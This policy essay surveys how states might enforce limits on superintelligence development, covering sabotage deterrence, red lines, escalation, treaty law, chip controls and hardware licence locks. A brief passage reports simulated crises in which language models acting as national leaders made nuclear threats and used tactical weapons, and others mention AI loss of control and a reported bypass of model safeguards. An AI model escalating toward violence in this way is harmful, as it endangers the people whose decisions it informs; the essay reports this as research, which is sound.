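A threat to sabotage dangerous AI projects is useful only if governments can recognise such projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and needlessly start a conflict. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. Arnold adds that the work is spread over many laboratories, and that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing it.

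Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, whereas no instrument gives a comparable reading of what an AI system could do.

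Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would misread each other in any such race, and that MAIM at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. This is partly right, since a frightened state might attack even without a doctrine for it. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a certain kind of project will find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report that one exists.

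MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis that does not speak for the whole institute, argues that the case for inspections is also circular. Governments are supposed to gain access to each other's projects by threatening sabotage, but they need that access to aim the threat properly. Abecassis thinks they might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which comes close to blackmail.

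The critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, a point at which an attack would follow. Unlike a missile launch, which is a single event, the automation of AI research happens gradually, and a developer could advance in steps too small to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that the relevant abilities arrive together, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and its developers cannot predict by how much.

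Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, since thousands of AIs doing research with no human involvement would be hard to mistake for anything else. Abecassis fears that it could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

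Vague threats work better when the forbidden act is easy to see, so the power grid example favors the case for deterrence. Nobody knows beforehand exactly which attack on a grid would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would notice a national blackout. A recursion may be harder to detect, because a laboratory that replaced its last few human researchers with AI might look much the same from outside as it had the week before.

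### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies, so if someone corrupts the run, they can restart from the last good copy. Attacks on hardware have limits too. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, where people play the governments and companies in an AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen a game in which hacking or even air strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample.

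Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a government threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project if nothing worse can happen. If it gives in, it loses the project for certain, whereas if it ignores the threat, it loses the project only if the sabotage succeeds. To persuade it to stop, the rival would have to threaten further harm, such as attacks on targets outside AI. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. Punishment is usually more dangerous because it widens the dispute.

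Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might continue its project anyway, but say MAIM would still be useful because the state would have to divert money and engineers to protecting the project, which would slow it down. They add that refusing to stop or to admit inspectors would reveal the state's intentions to other governments. Delaney suggests that if China claimed to have planted hidden flaws in American models, whether or not it was true, American commanders might hesitate to trust those models with anything important.

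Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre built underground for protection would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that data centres will remain such vulnerable targets. A developer could rebuild a damaged site, move the training elsewhere or divide it among many smaller sites. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends heavily on frontier training continuing to need a few enormous clusters, and nobody can promise that it will for the decade or more that a treaty might have to last.

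Better defences might not make the situation safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to spying and hacking, missile attacks would be the only threat left. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a rival.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

According to Wildeford and Delaney, MAD works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and traceable to its sender. Enough weapons would survive to answer it, and they would reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney find four of these features missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful.

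Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and the prospect of sabotage may deter even a developer that could never prove who was responsible. This answers several items on the list, but it sits uneasily with their claim that a state could use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it had gone too far. Such a warning works only if the victim knows that it was attacked and who ordered the attack. If a training run fails for no clear reason, its developers may fix it and carry on.

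In his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War never became open war between the superpowers because neither could gain by striking first, so both could safely wait. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose everything, so each would watch the other's laboratories for signs that it was time to strike. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Iran is also a favorable comparison for an attacker, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

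### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The two countries most likely to carry out or suffer these attacks both have nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Either country could therefore deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which they read as a warning that a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the possibility of American domination, which may never come if the technology disappoints, to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as evidence that vague warnings work. But if the threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect the power plants that supply an AI cluster, and so deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

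The steps between hacking and nuclear attack may be less effective than they look. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A rival might not need to, since it could gain valuable months by wrecking the one cluster running a recursion. But if hacking failed and the work was spread across many sites, the next step certain to work might be nuclear. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would burn out electronics across the continent, though he thinks China is much more likely to use cyberattacks.

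Even a limited attack could escalate. Data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI developers, so the victim might mistake an attempt to stop one training run for the first move in a larger war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect military AI to shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and fear that some states may hand part of the decision to machines. They add that a government might enter a confrontation overestimating its chances because it did not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

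Fear of being attacked could also be a reason to attack. Arnold describes a government that believes its rival will strike once the government comes close to superintelligence. Even if neither side wants a war, that government may decide to strike first, and the rival, anticipating this, may try to strike earlier still.

Taiwan makes all of this worse, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from the island, which China claims and the United States might defend. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the odds that a crisis there becomes a war. Delaney notes that, conversely, if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, China would find it much easier to contemplate attacking American data centres.

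Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, particularly while many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The Cuban case is only partly encouraging for MAIM. President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles that he could show to the world, chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some advisers wanted, and settled the crisis with a bargain in which he privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

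A threat can have an effect even if nobody would sensibly carry it out. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, 2026) uses an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely until the other gives in. Limited sabotage could put the same kind of pressure on a rival by creating a real chance of disaster, and each new confrontation would create that chance again.

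Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the alternative is a secretive, heavily defended race in which frightened states attack without an agreed escalation ladder. Barnett and Scher's comparison of four possible futures partly supports this. They rate the risk of war as high both under MAIM's mutual threats of sabotage and if the United States races for dominance. They rate it as medium if governments go on leaving AI mostly to companies, and low under a verified international halt.

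### Formal models and war games

Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three steps and gives each a probability. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as intended. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would *not* back down, so the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the intended one. All these figures rest on one analyst's judgements.

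Game theorists have reached similarly uneasy results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike made the contest less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals learn to cooperate. Prospects improved only when the model included dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. In the basic game both countries carry out the sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat will be enough.

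*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows more precisely why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. Let V be the value of winning a nuclear war, π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it fails, and I the fixed cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when V exceeds about 12, but one with a 10% chance is worthwhile only when V exceeds 910. Weapons that can survive an attack keep π low, so neither side strikes first.

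In the AI race as the paper models it, the loser has no such protection. The winner either controls its AI and dominates everyone, or loses control and ruins its rival as well as itself, so a state gains little safety by holding back. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says in a commentary that states therefore race even when the odds of catastrophe are high, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Defenders of MAIM can answer that states would act before anyone won. Under the model, the threat would have to come that early, because afterwards the loser might have nothing left to retaliate with.

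*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) offers only indirect evidence on the question. It describes 21 simulated crises between fictional nuclear powers, with language models as the leaders. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, according to King's College London, where Payne teaches. Accounts conflict on how often the models used smaller, tactical nuclear weapons. King's describes their use as less common than threats, while *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports it in 95% of games. The crises concerned matters such as territory and scarce resources rather than AI projects, and no human leader took part, so the results are mainly a warning against letting such models advise a government that is considering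 an attack.

How seriously leaders take superintelligence may matter more than any of these calculations. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a RAND study of preventive attack, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for advocates of MAIM, because a government will threaten sabotage only if it believes the danger is real, and that belief may also lead it to go beyond threats.

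### Sabotage behind a treaty

MAIM and a treaty could each supply something the other lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any agreement not backed by the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja describe their escalation ladders and inspections as "scaffolding" for agreements that governments could enforce. Despite their doubts, Wildeford and Delaney outline a similar approach, in which the United States and China would negotiate red lines, develop better verification and agree on what would follow a violation.

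The treaty would help mainly by setting a limit that inspectors can check. Abecassis wants deterrence to begin much earlier than a recursion, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centres. A violator caught at that stage would still be some distance from superintelligence, so other governments could start with mild measures. The treaty would also remove the circularity in the demand for inspections, since members would have granted access when they joined. And it would change what counts as normal. Today a large training run is ordinary business and attacking one would be an outrage, but if a run broke a treaty, its owner would be in the wrong before anyone attacked it.

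Reciprocity also matters. Delaney expects the United States to react violently if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, but to be much more willing to stop if China stopped too. A treaty could make that mutual commitment to stop explicit.

Sabotage would give members a way to act when the treaty's institutions were deadlocked. Disrupting a forbidden training run would kill far fewer people than bombing the building, and even a delay of a few weeks could give inspectors time to get in. But secret attacks are hard to reconcile with a system of rules, because a government that denies responsibility cannot publish its reasons or submit to a review. Members might also come to suspect sabotage behind every hardware failure. Saboteurs could use the inspectors' records to choose targets, which would give states a reason to hide things from inspectors. Negotiators could reduce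 these problems by requiring members to report any sabotage they carry out, in confidence and soon afterwards, though the members most likely to use sabotage would be reluctant to agree.

Threatened sabotage would work as a backstop only while data centres stayed vulnerable, so the treaty would need to limit their defences, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. That precedent is mixed, since the United States withdrew in 2002 to build such defences. Several RAND researchers recommend the opposite course. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each hides, disperses and strengthens its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, modelled on the measures that stabilised the nuclear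 rivalry. This approach would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make a treaty violator's data centres much harder to disable.

The choice between these approaches depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no one could gain total power at any single moment. If he is right, a government can absorb a rival's advances and respond to each in turn. But a resilient country could still lose its independence within a year or two if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about recursion, and would want some means of stopping its rival.

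Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a dangerous project together. Like the shared digital keys that Finke describes, they would stop a project openly and by prior consent rather than in secret, and a shutdown would be much harder than sabotage to mistake for the start of a war. Governments would have to install them before a crisis, while each still believed that the others might one day switch off its own project.

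## The case for inspections, sanctions and chip controls without force

A government that breached an AI treaty could lose its supply of chips, its export earnings and its standing with other states without being attacked. Several proposals rely only on such penalties. Governments can impose them early, on evidence too weak to justify a military strike, and lift them if the evidence turns out to be wrong. States that would never agree to a treaty authorising attacks on their own territory might accept the risk of losing imports.

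An American case from June 2026 gives some idea of how reversible such measures are. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's two most capable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide them to any foreigner. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public regained access to one after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the order as a blunt tool and calls for a standing agency with proportionate remedies. The order was a domestic measure, and the government's worry may have been justified, but it destroyed no data centres. Reversal is never complete, because a country that wrongly loses its chips for a year cannot recover the lost time, though this matters less under a treaty that also holds back its rivals.

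### What a wronged state may lawfully do

The mildest measures need no legal excuse because they are unfriendly but break no obligation. Lawyers call such acts retorsion, and examples include recalling an ambassador, ending a research exchange or refusing to sell chips. World Trade Organization rules limit export bans but make an exception for essential security interests, which the United States invoked when China challenged its chip controls in 2022. Retorsion is also the main lawful option against a state that never joined the treaty or has properly left it, because such a state has broken no promise.

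Countermeasures go further, because they are acts that would normally be unlawful. Suppose the United States has promised by treaty to supply China with cloud computing, and China starts a forbidden training run. The United States could stop the service as a countermeasure, to make China stop the run. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding customary law.

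Under Article 49, a countermeasure must aim to bring the violator back into compliance, not to punish it, and should as far as possible let normal relations resume afterwards. Article 50 rules out the threat or use of force and any measure that violates fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach. Article 52 requires the wronged state to first demand that the violator comply, then give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it may skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand. Article 53 requires it to stop once the violator complies.

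The exception for urgent cases could matter a great deal for AI. Lawyers usually illustrate it with a state that freezes bank accounts before their owner can empty them. Cutting off rented chips during a training run would be a close parallel, since a few days' notice might give the violator enough time to finish.

A proportionate response to a treaty breach need not be identical to it. In the 1970s France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. Arbitrators decided in 1978 that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share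 of a common river. By these standards, a government could probably withhold new chips from a country that hid a large cluster, but could not wreck a country's banking system over a late declaration.

If a state takes countermeasures and its accusation turns out to be wrong, it has itself broken the law and owes compensation. Governments whose evidence is doubtful would therefore do better to begin with retorsion.

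The law is less clear about who besides the direct victim may act. Article 54 preserves the right of other states to take "lawful measures" but does not settle whether these include countermeasures. Many governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 although Russia had attacked Ukraine rather than them, and lawyers still argue about the legal basis. An AI treaty might avoid most of this difficulty because Article 42 treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's example is a disarmament treaty. A forbidden attempt to build ASI would surely meet that test, but a missing inspection report might not. Negotiators could remove the doubt by listing the breaches to which any member may respond.

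### Why suspending the treaty could defeat its purpose

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets states suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty with many members, the others can do this by unanimous agreement, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A specially affected member can suspend the treaty in its own relations with the violator. If the breach radically changes everyone's position, any innocent member can suspend its own obligations altogether. A state using these rights must give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

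Suspending a treaty in response to a breach makes sense for a trade agreement, where each side withdraws the benefits it had granted, but it could be disastrous for a ban on ASI. If China started a forbidden training run, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties might free the United States, India and France to start their own. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in a similar way. The United States suspended it in February 2019 over a Russian missile and left six months later, after which neither country was bound by the ban.

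The treaty's own terms override Article 60, so the drafters can prevent this. They could allow members to suspend a violator's access to shared computing, safety research or chip supplies while the training limit continued to bind everyone. A government that wanted an excuse to race might still claim that the whole agreement had collapsed, but acting on that claim would break the treaty.

### Who would impose the penalty, and what the violator would lose

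The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would let safety institutes close to the developer decide whether to order a pause. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and how the company is run. A pause would stop the dangerous work directly, whereas a trade sanction does so only indirectly. The developer would also lose time and money during the pause.

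The institutes would need grounds for a pause, and the British one warns that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, an AI researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, thinks that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty, would instead make developers prove that their systems are safe. Their rule is much easier to enforce, because auditors could stop a training run without first having to show how dangerous it was.

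Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. A bad audit does some damage to a government's reputation, but it will not stop a government that is running the forbidden project itself, so other states then need something they can withhold from that government.

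Chips are the obvious export to restrict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check whether each country regulates its AI companies properly. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would withhold advanced chips from countries whose systems the agency had not certified. Belfield notes that the chip supply chain suits such controls better than the nuclear supply chain does. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

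Under Belfield's agreement, a violator would lose access to future chips but keep the ones it has. This would be a serious loss because the largest training runs keep growing, but it would matter less to a state that had already stockpiled enough chips for its planned run. The countries that make the chips would also be hard to punish. Other countries could not withhold chips from the United States, for example, because American companies design them.

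Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had earlier suggested certifying countries rather than companies, and linking certification to trade in AI hardware and products. Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, proposing a standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, rather than sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries because mistakes with risky customers can cost them billions in fines. About 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the FATF's standards.

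A comparable AI body would certify governments, and members would refuse to trade AI technology with countries on its list. Trager imagines the Netherlands withholding chip-making machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. Companies that rent out computing power would look for and report suspicious activity, as banks do, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of his essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026). The United States and China would be subject to the same rules but would hold permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, so either could presumably keep itself off the list. But each member would still control its own exports, so the Netherlands could withhold its machines even if the core group failed to agree.

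The FATF has changed the laws of many countries that depend on foreign banks. It has had less success with governments that have given up on access to the world's banks, such as North Korea, which has been on its blacklist for more than a decade. An AI blacklist would probably work similarly. It would be most effective against countries that want to buy chips and sell AI services, and least effective against one that has decided superintelligence is worth isolation. Trager concedes that the body he proposes could not stop secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections, but he sees it as something governments could set up in months and strengthen later. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which recommends the UN's aviation agency as a model, says the idea of a standards body has powerful supporters in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

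Other countries might act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, as summarised by PYMNTS, want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join the European Union's members in closing their combined markets to AI companies that refuse testing and independent audits. A company that refused would lose customers even if its own government opposed the rules.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a narrower bargain between the United States and China. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on which breaches were significant and what consequences would follow, such as enhanced inspection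 or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

Enhanced inspection is a heavy penalty because it can expose a country's secrets. Daley points out that the data needed to check a training run can also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A violator might refuse inspection for that reason, so the suspension of market access has to be ready as the next step. Daley leaves open whom both governments would trust to judge ambiguous evidence, and this may be the hardest thing for a two-member council to agree on.

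### Locks, keys and hosts

All these penalties require a decision, so a deadlocked council could not impose them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. The most literal brake would be a mechanism built into the chip.

A chip could need a new digital licence at regular intervals. A protected circuit would check the licence, count down the use it allowed, and stop or slow the chip when that ran out. Several states could each hold part of the signing key, as in the shared-key proposals that Finke describes. If any three of five key-holders can approve a licence, it takes three refusals to stop the chips, but if all five must approve, it takes only one. If the United States and China were the only key-holders and both had to sign, each would have a veto over the other's computing.

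Under the MIRI draft, a suspected run continues while the United States and China disagree about an inspection, but with licences, a disagreement would stop the chips. The snapback provision in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly, restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Licences also have one advantage over a remote off-switch. A chip's owner can block an incoming command by unplugging the network cable, but cannot obtain a missing signature that way.

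Time limits on licences alone would be too crude. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would finish before a monthly licence expired, while a weekly licence would stop it at roughly 6 × 10²³. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could do the whole run in under three hours. The licence would have to limit the number of operations, or how many chips can work together. Somebody would also have to distinguish forbidden training from the ordinary use of finished models, which also takes enormous numbers of operations.

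Chip locks are unusually easy to justify legally, but harder to justify politically. A government that has agreed to the locks has consented to their use, so withholding a licence under the treaty's rules is neither force nor a countermeasure that needs its own justification. But anyone who holds or steals the keys could threaten a rival's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute. Governments could reduce this danger by exempting small clusters and by slowing chips in stages instead of stopping them at once.

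Hosting data centres in third countries would allow some enforcement without force. If the largest American and Chinese clusters were in Switzerland or Singapore, for example, the host could cut their electricity after a finding that the treaty had been breached, acting on its own soil and under its own law. The Iran nuclear deal is a rough precedent. Under it, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015. But a host country could also seize the chips or yield to pressure from one side, and neither the United States nor China is likely to put its military AI where another government controls the power supply.

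In 2026 these ideas are at very different stages. Hosting requires consent but no new technology. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that checks where its chips are, but a customer who wants to cheat can decline to install it. Chips designed around a single approved model also exist, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group that proposed inference-only chips in October. Few companies buy these chips because new models quickly make them obsolete, but a pause on new models would remove that problem.

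Licences controlled by several states remain a proposal. The circuits enforcing them would have to withstand an owner with a national laboratory and months to take the chip apart, and the millions of chips already in use lack these circuits. Belfield therefore puts hardware locks late in his sequence, after serial numbers, a registry, custody records and random audits. Software could help in the meantime. One scheme he describes would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for cheat-proof hardware, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such audits could begin much sooner than hardware locks, but auditors can only report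 a violation that a lock would stop.

### When the target makes its own chips

The threat to withhold chips weakens as the target country learns to make its own. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites the 7-nanometre chips SMIC made for a Huawei phone as evidence that this is already happening in China. Withholding chips from one country also gives every other country a reason to build its own supply, so the penalty may work best the first time.

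A frontier training cluster is much harder to produce than a phone processor, however. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, which buys its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. A single machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Mint article, so smuggling one would be difficult. The article estimates that going significantly beyond today's frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. China could make some advanced chips at home and still be far short of that number.

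ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models, research and leaked secrets. A treaty's members could therefore withhold access to their models as well as to chips, and this would still have an effect after a country opened its own chip factories. The estimate is for a country that is behind, however, and a country already in the lead would have less to lose.

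Leaks in the chip controls are a more immediate problem than Chinese chip factories. The American rules of November 2026 covered chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, but Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, finds that they leave significant loopholes. A treaty would help because it would give the states that host data centres their own duty to report customers, so they would no longer merely be obeying Washington.

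China cannot be deterred by the threat of a chip cut-off that is already in place. American chip policy would be more useful for enforcing a treaty if the United States first restored access to members in good standing, then withdrew it after a breach. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, recommends the opposite before a treaty. He thinks both parties in Congress would probably support stronger export controls, and that these would improve the American position in any negotiation with China. The two ideas are compatible if Washington is really willing to relax the controls once it has a treaty. If Beijing doubts that, the controls only give it another reason to build its own chip factories.

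Nuclear agreements have offered reliable fuel supplies to states that gave up making their own fuel. An AI treaty could promise chips for permitted uses to members that accept monitoring of their chip factories. Keeping this promise would cost little compared with the duplicate factories members would otherwise build, but a government that remembered the chip export controls of the 2020s might not want to rely on it.

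### Chips and rare earths in 2025

Sanctions between the United States and China hurt both countries, as they did in 2025. After President Trump raised tariffs in April, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Car makers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. The United States, meanwhile, halted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The H20 ban cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in written-off stock and commitments.

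By July China was issuing more licences for rare earths, and the United States had lifted the software restrictions and agreed to let the H20 be sold again. The truce broke down in late September, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on the list. China replied in October with much wider controls, which covered foreign products containing even tiny amounts of its rare earths, and Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, both sides suspended their newest controls for a year.

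The episode suggests that neither country could easily discipline the other, although neither was enforcing a treaty. The United States relaxed controls that it had justified on security grounds because it needed to get minerals back. A country could likewise lift a sanction for breaking an AI treaty in exchange for magnets. The law would offer limited help. A violator may not lawfully retaliate against a valid countermeasure, but it will deny the breach and claim that its own measures are the lawful ones.

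A complete break would be even more expensive. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, puts the cost to the American economy at more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. He warns that separating the chip industries alone would hurt Taiwan and other American partners. He adds that China's dependence on foreign trade gives Beijing more to lose from a war over Taiwan. The harshest sanctions would cut off that trade, and so remove one reason for a violator not to do worse.

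The same events also support the case for penalties without force. Two nuclear powers did each other serious economic damage, stopped, and repaired much of it within months. A comparable exchange of air strikes would probably not have ended in a one-year suspension. The dispute also showed that the United States is vulnerable. Most proposals to withhold chips are implicitly aimed at other countries, since American companies and their allies dominate the supply. Restricting rare earth exports is one of the few ways China could punish an American breach, and the Mint article includes rare earths among the materials a training pause would need to control.

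The treaty can also reduce the temptation to bargain away sanctions. If it specifies a narrow penalty for each breach, and members apply that penalty together, the violator has to negotiate with all of them instead of offering minerals to one. A written rule against withholding food, medicine or materials for permitted industries would help keep the dispute from spreading. These measures would not have prevented the 2025 dispute, which began over tariffs, but a government that bargained away an agreed penalty would have to explain itself to its partners.

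### When the model is already finished

A state that has completed a forbidden model may accept the sanctions. In Daley's view, a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a training run only after somebody has copied the finished model.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to model two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of punishment works while there is plenty of time left to punish, but as AGI approaches, that time shrinks and a state that cheats faces less punishment.

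Some invented figures show how quickly the expected cost of cheating falls as a violator nears completion of its system. Suppose sanctions would cost the violator $20 billion a month until the system was complete, and it has an even chance of being caught at the start. With two years to go, the expected cost is half of $480 billion, or $240 billion. With three months to go, it is $30 billion, about the price of a large data centre. If the finished system would make the violator powerful enough to ignore the sanctions, they would deter it least just before completion, when the temptation to cheat was greatest.

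RAND's researchers recommend designing penalties well before AGI arrives, to apply once it does. For instance, members might agree that a state that cheated would forfeit its share of the benefits from other countries' AI systems. That could deter a government that expected to remain one power among several, but would do little to deter one that expected to dominate everybody. In their model, a state that fears losing control of its own AI also has less reason to cheat, even without enforcement. But that fear will not restrain a government that thinks it can control the result, which is the kind most likely to cheat.

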